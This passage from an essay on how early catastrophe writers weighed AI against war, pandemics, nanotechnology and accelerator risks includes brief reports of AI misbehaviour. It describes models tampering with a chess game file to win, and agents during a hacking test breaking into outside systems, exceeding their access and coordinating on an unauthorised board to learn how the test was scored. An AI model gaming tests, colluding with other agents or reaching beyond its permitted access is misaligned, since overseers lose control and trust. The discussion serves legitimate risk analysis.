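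They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction by any of the three, but they could not rule it out either. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so killing everyone is far harder than killing most people. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. An AI would also need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it while avoiding discovery, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

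Bostrom's entry does not discuss the last of these requirements, which may be the hardest. A machine that outlives its makers has to generate power, replace worn-out chips and run the mines and factories needed to make them. No system in 2026 could do anything like this. The objection is weaker against a careless machine, which might destroy people and then itself.

The first requirement is open to question for a similar reason. Bostrom's calculator never aims at extinction and kills people only because it uses up what they need. RAND would presumably reply that accidents leave survivors, and that somebody or something has to hunt them down. Whether that is right depends on how much of the world the machine takes over, which is the issue in the third step.

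### Tests on weaker machines

An AI can act through a computer without having a body. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game, for example by rewriting the file that recorded the position of the pieces. Models of an older type, such as GPT-4o, did so only after the researchers had told them that normal play would not work. The newer models tampered more readily, as Omohundro might have expected, but a handful of models is weak evidence of a trend.

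In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

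Both models had harmless tasks, but their instructions left out something that the people who wrote them took for granted. This is good evidence for a mild form of the second step of the AI chain, and it fairly closely resembles the example Bostrom invented in 2002. The o1-preview episode also supports part of the third step, since the model gained access that nobody had meant to give it. But the test was measuring hacking skill, so the attempt to break in is less surprising than the choice of target.

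Neither test provides evidence about the fourth step, because nobody was trying to stop the models. The models had no power over factories, laboratories or weapons, and neither test showed that a machine could turn success on a computer into control of the physical world. That part of the chain remains conjecture, as does a rapid, self-sustaining rise in capability like the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

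### AI as a normal technology

The best current case against the AI chain focuses on the chain's last two steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people confuse intelligence with power. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and humans owe most of theirs to tools and institutions rather than to their brains. An extremely capable machine could therefore have very little power unless people gave it some.

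They expect people to be slow to trust AI with important decisions. Hospitals, banks and power companies take years or decades to adopt new technology, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. A system would first have to prove itself in less important work. One that took its instructions disastrously literally, like the machine in Bostrom's example, would fail at that work and never be given control of anything larger.

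Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a machine's safety depends on more than its goal. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, and install devices that shut it down when something goes wrong. Defenders can use AI too, so attackers won't necessarily win as their abilities grow. The claim about an unbeatable opponent leaves out such measures, which officials can act on without first settling whether superintelligence is possible.

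Yudkowsky's tank story is a partial answer to the point about gradual trust. A system can do every minor job well and still fail when its situation changes, because the minor jobs never exposed the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that organisations extend trust in small steps and learn from each failure, which is how aviation became safe. That works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from.

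A system can also get access without being trusted with it. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to let o1-preview use the software that ran its test. It got in through a configuration mistake, though engineers know how to prevent mistakes of that kind.

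## The view that hazards with precedents come first

An author who accepts that machines could do great harm may still choose to write about past disasters first. Wars, epidemics and eruptions have recorded dates and death tolls, which anyone can use to estimate how often to expect another. No comparable record existed for artificial intelligence in 2005. Among the early catastrophe writers, Smil relied most heavily on the record of past events.

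### Smil's choice of hazards

In *The Next 50 Years*, Smil (2005) estimated the likelihood of three classes of sudden catastrophe: natural disasters, viral pandemics and "transformational" wars, which change the course of world history. He then compared them with other dangers, including terrorism and the risks people take voluntarily. He distinguished known risks, which have happened before, from plausible risks that have never happened and speculative ones that may not be possible.

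His 2008 book also defined a catastrophe partly by its frequency. In The New York Review of Books' summary, the event must strike within minutes to months, have profound effects on at least a large region, and happen at least once every million years. Only three kinds of natural physical event qualified: collisions with large objects from space, massive volcanic eruptions, and tsunamis caused by volcanoes sliding into the sea.

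Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection of the same year used a looser test. According to Baum's (2009) review in *Risk Analysis*, the editors counted any event that causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Like Rees, Baum notes that an improbable event can still be a serious risk. A severe enough AI disaster would meet that threshold, though it would fail a test based on how often such disasters have happened.

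Smil left some room for unfamiliar hazards. The chapter on sudden catastrophes in *Global catastrophes and trends* (Smil, 2008) covers asteroids, volcanoes, influenza, war and terrorism, then ends with a section called "Imaginable surprises". But AI does not seem prominent in the book. Two reviews, Martin Lewis's *Predicting the future* in Issues in Science and Technology and Charles Perrow's in American Scientist (2009), between them discuss the book's views on topics from fusion power to American obesity without mentioning intelligent machines. Smil may have given them little space because they had no precedent, but this is an inference from his method.

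### The chance of another great war

Smil could make an estimate for war because there was a record of past wars. *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, an excerpt from the 2008 book, lists five wars that had a lasting effect on the whole world. Together they lasted 42 years out of two centuries and killed about 95 million people, on a conservative estimate.

| War | Years | Years since the previous one began |
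|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 1796–1815 | |
| Taiping rebellion in China | 1851–1864 | 55 |
| American Civil War | 1861–1865 | 10 |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 53 |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 25 |

The gaps average about 36 years, close to the 35 that Smil gives. He also draws on Lewis Fry Richardson, a mathematician who studied the statistics of war and concluded that wars break out largely at random. If that is right, each year has about a 1 in 35 chance of starting a great war, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through fifty years without one is then

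(34/35)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.23

which leaves a 77 per cent chance of at least one.

Smil's own answer was about 20 per cent. He doesn't show how he derived this from an interval of 35 years, and it is hard to see how he could have. The five wars filled 21 per cent of the two centuries, and the chance of avoiding a war is 23 per cent, so he may have mistaken one of those numbers for the chance of a new war. His answer would be right only if such wars came about once every 225 years. He thought developments such as the European Union might have made them rarer, but he presented 20 per cent as what the past two centuries implied.

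The apparent slip has little effect on his main conclusion, because he cared about the order of magnitude. He wanted to show that a great war was ten to a hundred times as likely as a globally destructive natural catastrophe, and a higher figure for war strengthens that claim. The best feature of his method is that he published his dates, so any reader can check the result.

Some of the work still depended on judgement. Smil admitted that historians have no agreed list of such wars. He left out the eighteenth century because most of it came before industrialisation, though it was less violent and including it would have lowered the estimate. He also left out the killings under Stalin and Mao, which together took more than 70 million lives, because he thought they reinforced changes that the great wars had started. With only five events, the estimate is also very uncertain. Even if wars break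 out at random and at a constant rate, five in two centuries is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a fifty-year chance anywhere from about 33 to 95 per cent.

### Influenza and accidental nuclear war

Smil was more confident about influenza. The New York Review of Books quotes him as putting the likelihood of another pandemic within fifty years at "virtually 100 percent", although he said its severity was largely a matter of speculation. In June 2009, less than a year after the book came out, the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic, the first for 41 years. By then the virus had reached 74 countries and killed 144 people.

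A coronavirus caused the pandemic that began in 2020 and killed millions. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Smil had played down new pathogens such as Ebola to concentrate on new strains of influenza. An estimate based on influenza did not cover Covid-19, though one based on viral pandemics in general would have. How much an author can learn from past events therefore depends on which ones he groups together.

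Accidental nuclear war presented him with a different problem, since there had been hundreds of false alarms and no war. He discusses a calculation by the scholar Alan Phillips. Suppose that each of 20 known American incidents had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. The chance of getting through all of them is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about the chance of surviving one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette. Smil called this "at once correct reasoning and a meaningless calculation", because nobody could give any of the incidents a definite probability. If the chance was 0.1 per cent each time, the answer is 98 per cent, and if it was 5 per cent, the answer is 36 per cent.

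Smil still wrote at length about nuclear war, a disaster that had never happened, even though he would not put a number on it. He called the risk frightening, described the accidents and false alarms, and thought it reasonable to argue that accidental launches were becoming more likely as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. American Scientist reports that he considered nuclear war one of the two most likely cataclysms, along with pandemic influenza. He could have treated AI in the same way. The main difference is that the warheads existed and had already come close to being launched, whereas the machines that worried Bostrom did not exist.

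### The case for starting with the record

Governments have to justify their spending to people who don't share their fears, and figures on how often a hazard occurs help them do it. The New York Review of Books repeats Smil's comparison that in the first five years of this century, more Americans died on the roads every month than in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critics of counter-terrorism spending can use that comparison, and defenders can check the figures and argue about what they leave out. Asteroids kill far fewer people than road accidents or terrorism, but astronomers can count them, and Smil urged NASA to develop ways to deflect dangerous ones.

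Without data on how often a hazard occurs, whoever imagines the largest disaster has an advantage. Suppose an official hears that a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths. If somebody else puts the chance at one in ten thousand, the expected toll rises to 800,000, which may be enough to push a real disease down the list of priorities. The official can't use past events to choose between the two estimates, and the next person may describe a different invention with equally large numbers.

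People who accept that new hazards are possible can also put known ones first, because money and attention are limited. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books worried that images of future problems could distract people from present ones, and pointed out that roughly one person in seven was chronically hungry. With hunger that widespread, a few paragraphs on thinking machines might have seemed enough in 2008.

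### The limits of trial and error

Bostrom thought that long experience with ordinary disasters had left people badly prepared for existential risks. His examples of ordinary disasters include dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, the Black Death and both world wars. People have learned to manage such dangers by trial and error, which works because somebody survives each error. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so a society that waits for the first example before taking precautions will never take them.

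A survey that covers only hazards with precedents can miss serious new ones, such as nuclear weapons. One written in early 1938 about the next fifty years could have covered war and influenza at length, but it would have left out atomic bombs, which destroyed two cities seven years later and created the danger that Smil ranked among the worst. Lewis similarly complained in Issues in Science and Technology that Smil's book gave too little attention to "unknown unknowns", events that nobody can yet imagine. He recommended the work of Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who calls rare and unprecedented events "black swans".

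Still, someone writing in 1938 would have needed evidence from physics to take such a weapon seriously, and that evidence came within months. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. No such bomb had ever exploded, so he relied on laboratory results. There can be good evidence for a hazard without precedent, but somebody has to supply it, and in 2002 an explanation of how an AI might cause a catastrophe was still mostly missing.

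### Records that only survivors can read

Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom described another difficulty in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The worst disasters may be missing from the record, because people can study only the history of a planet on which people survived.

If a hazard strikes half of 1,000 planets with intelligent life, and nine strikes out of ten kill everyone, inhabitants remain on the 500 planets that were not struck and on 50 that were. Of these 550 planets, only 50, or about 9 per cent, have inhabitants who will find a strike in their past, although the true chance of one was 50 per cent. If every strike killed everyone, no inhabitants would find one.

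The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that people's inability to observe a past catastrophe that would have wiped them out does not bias estimates based on the historical record. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is itself evidence that a hazard is rare, since people are more likely to be alive to ask the question if it is. Someone who takes that into account can treat a record without such catastrophes as reassuring in the ordinary way.

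The effect matters little for most of what Smil counted, whoever is right. Neither influenza nor the Napoleonic Wars came close to killing everyone, and astronomers can compare the Earth's craters with those on the Moon, where an impact would have killed nobody. The effect matters even less for AI. There had been no machine catastrophe by 2005 because no machine could cause one, which is a much simpler explanation than that nobody survived to record one. For the same reason, the absence of past catastrophes gave no grounds for confidence about machines that nobody had yet built.

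### Dangers that come easily to mind

People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit availability in 1973. In a 1978 study Fischhoff co-wrote, people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma did, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. News outlets report tornadoes but seldom report deaths from asthma.

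Yudkowsky applied the idea to global risks in a second chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection. He cited research which found that people who had experienced small floods tended to treat them as the worst that could happen. People find it even harder to feel threatened by something that has never happened, so they may feel safe from it without reason.

This is a useful warning to readers of catastrophe books, but a poor criticism of Smil, because counting is one of the best remedies for the bias. He included the Taiping rebellion even though he expected it to puzzle readers who did not know Chinese history. It killed about 20 million people, more than the First World War by his estimate. Availability also does not always make people underrate AI, since films have made a machine catastrophe easy to picture.

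### Whether anyone can put a probability on extinction by AI

Narayanan and Kapoor updated the case for relying on precedents in a 2024 article, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can justify a probability by counting past car crashes, and astronomers can justify one by calculating an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Neither method works for extinction by AI, as Yudkowsky had already acknowledged, so forecasters have only their personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not impose costly restrictions based on judgements that reasonable people can reject.

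The largest attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people who had predicted shorter-term events exceptionally well, exchanged arguments for months, and the organisers offered rewards for persuasive ones. The table gives the median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

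| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction by AI is about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because an official who asked both groups would get very different answers and have no accepted way to choose between them.

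But the two groups disagreed by a similar factor about extinction through nuclear war, even though people have built, tested and used nuclear weapons. They differed only by a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe. Past events seem to help a good deal in estimating the risk of similar disasters, but much less in estimating the risk of extinction from any cause. If unreliable estimates are a reason to leave extinction by AI out of policy, they are nearly as good a reason to leave out extinction by nuclear war, which few people would accept.

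Both groups also ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about nineteen times the chance of a 1 km asteroid striking in a century. Someone who trusts these forecasts can't justify giving asteroids a chapter and AI a paragraph by saying that asteroids are the greater risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that there is no reason to trust the forecasts, since success at predicting elections or prices over a few months is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

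The institute's 2025 follow-up reviewed some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts, including the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had put it at 2.3 per cent and specialists at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had therefore underestimated progress in mathematics, the more sceptical superforecasters by a wider margin. This is a reason to be wary of any low estimate that relied on slow progress, but it doesn't show how dangerous a very capable machine would be.

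A government that declines to use a probability must still decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or nobody can reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of beliefs about the danger. Smil reached much the same position through different reasoning. The New York Review of Books explains that he wanted "no-regrets" decisions, whose benefits would justify them even if the original risk assessment proved completely wrong. Issues in Science and Technology lists new antiviral drugs and lower energy use among his examples.

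The same rule can work for AI. Better security on the computers that run power stations, for instance, would keep out human criminals even if no AI ever tried to break in. But officials are unlikely to look for such steps against a danger nobody has described to them.

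## Whether these reasons explain the short entries

Distance or lack of precedent can't fully explain why an author wrote only a few lines on AI if he wrote at length about another danger that was just as distant or unprecedented. Bostrom is the best author to test this on, because he covered two other kinds of technological disaster that had never happened. He wrote nearly four times as many words about the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as about badly programmed superintelligence, and about three times as many about physics disasters, which he thought less likely than AI to wipe us out.

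### Three hazards compared

The table shows how well each reason fitted the three hazards in about 2002.

| Reason | AI | Nanotechnology | Accelerator physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far off, or impossible to date | Yes | Yes | Partly: accelerators were running, but some disasters needed far higher energies |
| Record of failed promises | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Familiar from science fiction | Yes | Yes | Less so |
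| No clear causal pathway | Yes | No | No, though the best theories ruled the disasters out |
| No precedent | Yes | Yes | Yes, but cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally |

Three of the five reasons apply to nanotechnology about as well as they apply to AI. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, came out in 2002. And nobody had built a machine that could eat the biosphere. Bostrom put nanotechnology first even though he recognized this last problem, remarking in a note that experience of small meteors helps us estimate the chance of a large one, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

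The third item on his list is even harder to reconcile with those three reasons. Bostrom argued that we may be living in a computer simulation, which somebody could shut down. Nobody can date such an event, it has no precedent that we know of, and it sounds at least as much like a film plot as a robot revolt does. He admitted that some readers might find it frivolous to list this beside nuclear war, but thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave it out while nobody had refuted his argument. The simulation entry is more than twice as long as the one on superintelligence. Since he was willing to publish it, he probably didn't keep his remarks on AI short to protect his reputation.

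Bostrom had also distinguished his own worry from the one in films. In another note, he called the chance that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war "extremely small".

The remaining reasons are the failed promises and the missing causal pathway. AI researchers had been missing their predicted dates for more than forty years, whereas Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology, published his popular book on it only in the mid-1980s. A writer who relied on track records therefore had a reason to trust AI forecasts less than nanotechnology forecasts. But Bostrom cited Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil in his entry on superintelligence without mentioning that earlier forecasts had failed. The failures are therefore a poor explanation for his short entry, though they might explain another writer's.

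### Grey goo was easier to describe

The causal pathway is the better candidate. Anyone can work through the grey goo disaster with a pencil. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and takes an hour to copy itself. The number of machines then doubles every hour, and after 100 hours they weigh

2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ kg ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ kg

or roughly as much as everything alive on Earth, leaving out the water. The figures for the machine are invented, but a reader can see what the disaster consists of and which assumption to attack.

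The physicist Robert Park disputed the assumption about food. Reviewing Rees's book for Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that grey goo posed no threat. He described the bacteria in every human gut as countless tiny machines that already devour what is around them and turn it into copies of themselves. In his account, they run out of food before they can turn the Earth into goo, because they can't make copies out of just anything and have no wings or legs to reach more food. Park expected nanomachines to stop for the same reason.

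This is a good argument that an accident is unlikely, but it is less convincing about deliberate misuse, because someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere would try to design a machine that could eat more things and travel further than bacteria can. Park could answer that bacteria have had billions of years to find new things to eat, and that an engineer is unlikely to do much better.

Bostrom agreed that accidents were the smaller worry and listed several ways to prevent them. Engineers could avoid self-copying machines altogether, make the machines depend on a rare chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He feared that people might not take such precautions if nanotechnology became part of an arms race. Some states might even choose a risky design because a threat that could get out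 of control can frighten an enemy more.

Park's review shows that nanotechnology's reputation was also in dispute. A physicist could put the risk at zero in print, and catastrophe writers still wrote plenty about it. Believers and sceptics could argue about precautions such as food supplies and sealed laboratories, but nobody had a similar list for superintelligence. When Bostrom recommended measures against particular risks, he suggested mapping asteroids, appointing a public watchdog for hazardous physics experiments, preparing for epidemics and drawing up a global strategy for nanotechnology. He listed no measures there for preventing badly programmed machines.

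A missing pathway could shorten an entry because the author concludes that the danger is less likely, or because he has less to say about it. The second explanation fits Bostrom much better, since he ranked superintelligence fourth of eleven.

His references support this. The 89-word entry on superintelligence cites eight works, while the much longer one on the misuse of nanotechnology cites five. But he attached seven of the eight to the words "superintelligent entity", and their titles mostly concern whether or when such machines will come. One of them is his own 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He cited only Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI* of 2001 for the danger itself. For nanotechnology he could draw on a paper by Robert Freitas on the limits to how far self-copying machines could consume the biosphere, and one by Mark Gubrud on international security. The Foresight Institute,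 which promotes nanotechnology, had also published safety guidelines.

The simulation entry fits this explanation less well, because it hardly describes a pathway to catastrophe either. Bostrom used most of its 200 words to give reasons to believe we might live in a simulation, an argument he had just set out in a working paper. An author's recent work may affect the length of an entry as much as the state of the literature does.

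### Accelerators came with a calculation

The amount of space given to physics disasters is odder, since Bostrom conceded that the ones he described seem impossible under the best current theories. In one, a particle accelerator makes a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of nuclear matter. In another, it makes a tiny black hole that sinks to the centre of the Earth and starts absorbing the planet.

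These fears had become a public controversy shortly before he wrote. Park recounts that some physicists suggested the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth or even the universe. The collider was meant to recreate the conditions of the first microsecond after the Big Bang. Every scientist agreed that a disaster was highly unlikely, but Park remarks that this did not greatly comfort the taxpayers who had paid for the machine. A catastrophe writer therefore had a real machine to write about and a controversy that readers might remember.

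He also had numbers, because physicists had used the Moon's survival to put an upper limit on the danger. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, sometimes much harder than particles collide in an accelerator. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argued that the physicists' most conservative assumptions supported no limit lower than 1 in 36,788. Like Park's argument about bacteria, the physicists' limit gave people something definite to dispute.

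Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the estimates for a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, to make a more general point. An expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the expert calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times what the expert reported. These numbers are only illustrative, but a writer can still have plenty to discuss after a reassuring calculation.

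The same point applies to any argument about AI, including an argument that it is safe, but in 2002 there was no calculation to check. Accelerator disasters took up space partly because physicists had worked hard to show that they would not happen. It probably also helped that Rees, a cosmologist, and Leslie, who had written about cosmology, both knew much more about the vacuum of space than about computer programs.

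### Reading and expertise

Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks, but his three explanations for this neglect do little to explain why his entry on AI is short. Nanotechnology was at least as new as AI, so the novelty of the technologies can't explain why he wrote more about nanotechnology.

The need to combine several disciplines may have been a greater obstacle for AI, since a good account of the danger needs computer science, some philosophy about goals and some economics about who would end up with power. The case against grey goo needs mainly chemistry and biology, though misuse is partly a political question, as Bostrom's worry about arms races shows. A dislike of depressing topics would hardly have deterred anyone already writing a book about the end of the world. All three reasons help to explain why there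 were so few surveys, but not how the surveys divided up their space.

Unfamiliarity with the literature may be a better explanation for Posner. MIRI lists work he seems to have missed, including 1990s papers by Roger Clarke, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, James Gips, and Blay Whitby. Yudkowsky, writing in 2006, said there were no major works on the subject to cite. MIRI and Yudkowsky can both be right if the literature consisted of scattered papers that a specialist wouldn't consider major and that an outsider would find much harder to come across than Kurzweil's popular book.

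If Posner's reading shaped his entry on artificial intelligence, it affected the content more than the length. It may have led him to worry about machines rebelling rather than about badly chosen goals, but a lawyer who had read only Kurzweil could still have written a whole chapter.

The Bayesian Investor Blog's reviewer guessed that a specialist in law and economics could add little on an engineering problem. That is plausible, but Posner's detailed analysis of particle accelerators, which are also an engineering problem, counts against it. Law can settle who has to approve a dangerous experiment even if judges couldn't design the equipment.

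A lack of technical knowledge doesn't seem to have stopped him elsewhere, either. The same reviewer noticed his claim that somebody had already built primitive nanotechnology assemblers, machines that would put molecules together piece by piece, and found no support for it in the book. Parson's explanation, that intelligent machines were still decades away, requires less guesswork.

Bostrom may also have kept his entry on superintelligence short because he could refer readers to another work. It is the only one of the eleven bangs for which he explicitly directs readers elsewhere for further analysis of the disaster itself. He treated nuclear policy similarly, mentioning a vast literature and saying he had nothing to add. That remark gives a reason for brevity, though the AI entry contains only the reference. If he did mean to leave the analysis of AI to others, he was relying on one document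 by a young researcher, not on decades of research by many people as he could for nuclear war.

### Whether a short entry meant a low estimate

Bostrom's list also allows a rough test of whether he wrote more about the hazards he thought most likely. His entry on physics disasters is the second longest of the eleven, and his entry on superintelligence is the ninth. The rank correlation between his order of likelihood and the length of the entries is about 0.4, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and about 0 means they are unrelated. Without the entry on the misuse of nanotechnology, it falls to about 0.2. With so few entries, either figure could easily arise by chance.

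This doesn't establish what the short entries in the other books meant. Leslie's early estimate of the total risk of extinction was low, which suggests that he also put the risk from computers low, but 110 words in a newspaper aren't enough to infer a figure.

### The 2008 conference

In July 2008 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford handed out an informal questionnaire at its four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that, before 2100, each kind of disaster would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction. The table gives the median answers.

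| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

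AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the highest-ranked cause of extinction. Its median was five times that for nuclear war and a hundred times that for natural pandemics. The median risk of extinction from all causes together was 19 per cent.

AI looks far less important in the first column, where it ranks seventh of the eight. The participants thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people. They gave AI the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many of them expected a machine capable of killing a billion people to go on and kill everyone. So an author could share these opinions and still give AI little space in a book about disasters that kill millions. Smil was writing about that kind of disaster, and Rees's fifty-fifty odds were for a serious setback to civilisation, which he thought most people would survive. Bostrom was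 writing about extinction and other permanent losses. Some of the differences in how these authors treated AI may therefore come from what they counted as a catastrophe rather than from disagreement about how machines would behave.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero, in which case the true medians are lower. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more likely after seeing it broken down into parts. Their report doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes presumably take them more seriously than most. They also didn't ask respondents when superintelligent machines would arrive. A 5 per cent answer could come from somebody who thought the machines had a 50 per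 cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of then killing everyone, or from somebody who reversed those two probabilities.

The conference is still useful evidence because the participants' opinions can be compared with the programme. Of the twenty talks besides the opening keynote, only one, by Yudkowsky, was mainly about AI, while three dealt with asteroids, comets and other threats from space. Ord and his colleagues spoke about the accelerator estimates, although, according to Anders Sandberg's blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), nobody there took physics disasters seriously. He listed the top extinction concerns as biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and disasters nobody had thought of yet. Evidently, participants could consider AI one of the greatest dangers even when very little of the programme was about it.

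A short list of risks from that week could leave AI out. Ronald Bailey's report on the opening evening, Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, named nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races as the biggest risks. It isn't clear whether he was repeating Bostrom's examples or choosing his own. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom's list for the near to mid-term included nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics and despotism. He treated powerful technologies that people had yet to develop as a different kind of risk. A reader who saw only the near-term list might have concluded that he didn't worry about AI.

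### The volume that accompanied it

Bostrom and Cirkovic launched their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* on the first evening. According to the publisher's description, 25 experts wrote about dangers that included nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and AI. Yudkowsky wrote a full chapter on AI.

The growth from 89 words to a chapter is probably due more to the format than to a change of opinion. Someone writing a general survey alone has to cover every hazard, including those they know least about. An editor can ask a specialist, who will normally produce a chapter whether the editor ranks the hazard first or tenth. This fits the explanations from expertise and reading rather well, since AI got more space once someone who had studied it wrote about it.

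A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor Blog called the AI chapter probably the most important in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, because few people trying to build an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it described. The reviewer found some of the chapter's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but thought its argument required only that whoever built an AI first would gain a significant advantage.

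The collection also suggests that AI was not the only risk with an unclear pathway to catastrophe. *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks* (2008), one of the more theoretical chapters, noted that the network of causes behind a catastrophe is often too complex to disentangle. This fairly describes a social collapse or a nuclear war. The main difference with AI was that few people had tried to describe the network at all.

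### Evidence that would settle the matter

Earlier drafts would be the most useful evidence about Bostrom's entries. He presented a version of his paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and his acknowledgements thank both Freitas and Gubrud, whose work he cites on nanotechnology. If the nanotechnology entries grew after that meeting while the AI entry stayed the same, the people who commented probably influenced their length. The audience alone can't have determined it, since he also thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

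For the other writers, letters to editors and publishers could show whether anyone asked for cuts or objected to robots. Posner's notes might show what he read about AI and when he decided to analyse only four risks in detail. Drafts could show whether an author cut a long passage on AI or never wrote more than a line, which would suggest different reasons for a short entry.

Interviews would be easier to arrange but less reliable, because anyone who wrote briefly about AI in 2003 now knows how much attention the subject later received, and may sincerely remember a better reason than they had. Questions about particular events, such as whether an editor set a word limit, would probably get more reliable answers than a general question about motives. Counting the words on AI in the complete books by Leslie, Rees, Posner and Smil would at least show how short their discussions were.

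## How the same writers later changed their assessments

A writer's later opinions are also evidence of why his earlier entry on AI was short. If he wrote little because AI seemed centuries away, he should start to worry once it looks closer. If he accepts that it may be close and still doesn't worry, something else was probably keeping his estimate of the risk low. This test shows which reason mattered to him, but not whether his new view is right, since people also change their minds for bad reasons. Neural networks began to improve dramatically in about 2012, so their progress can't explain a change of mind before then.

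### Rees and the Cambridge centre

Rees has left the fullest record. *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026) reports that Rees started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Around that time, Rees told the website io9 that academics mostly ignored or dismissed existential risks. Bostrom, one of the centre's advisers, thought it might increase humanity's total effort to secure its long-term future "by maybe one fifth". That estimate, if right, implies that very few people were working on the problem.

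Neural networks had only just begun to succeed, so the founders can hardly have been responding to that. Rees argued that many of the risks might be improbable but would have enormous consequences, and that hardly anyone was studying them. When io9 asked which technology worried him most, he wouldn't choose, because "we just don't know". He said that his odds for the century were about the same as in 2003. In his Guildhall lecture, the year after the book came out, he had treated his ignorance as a reason to make no prediction about superintelligent machines, but by 2012 he saw it as a reason to pay researchers to investigate.

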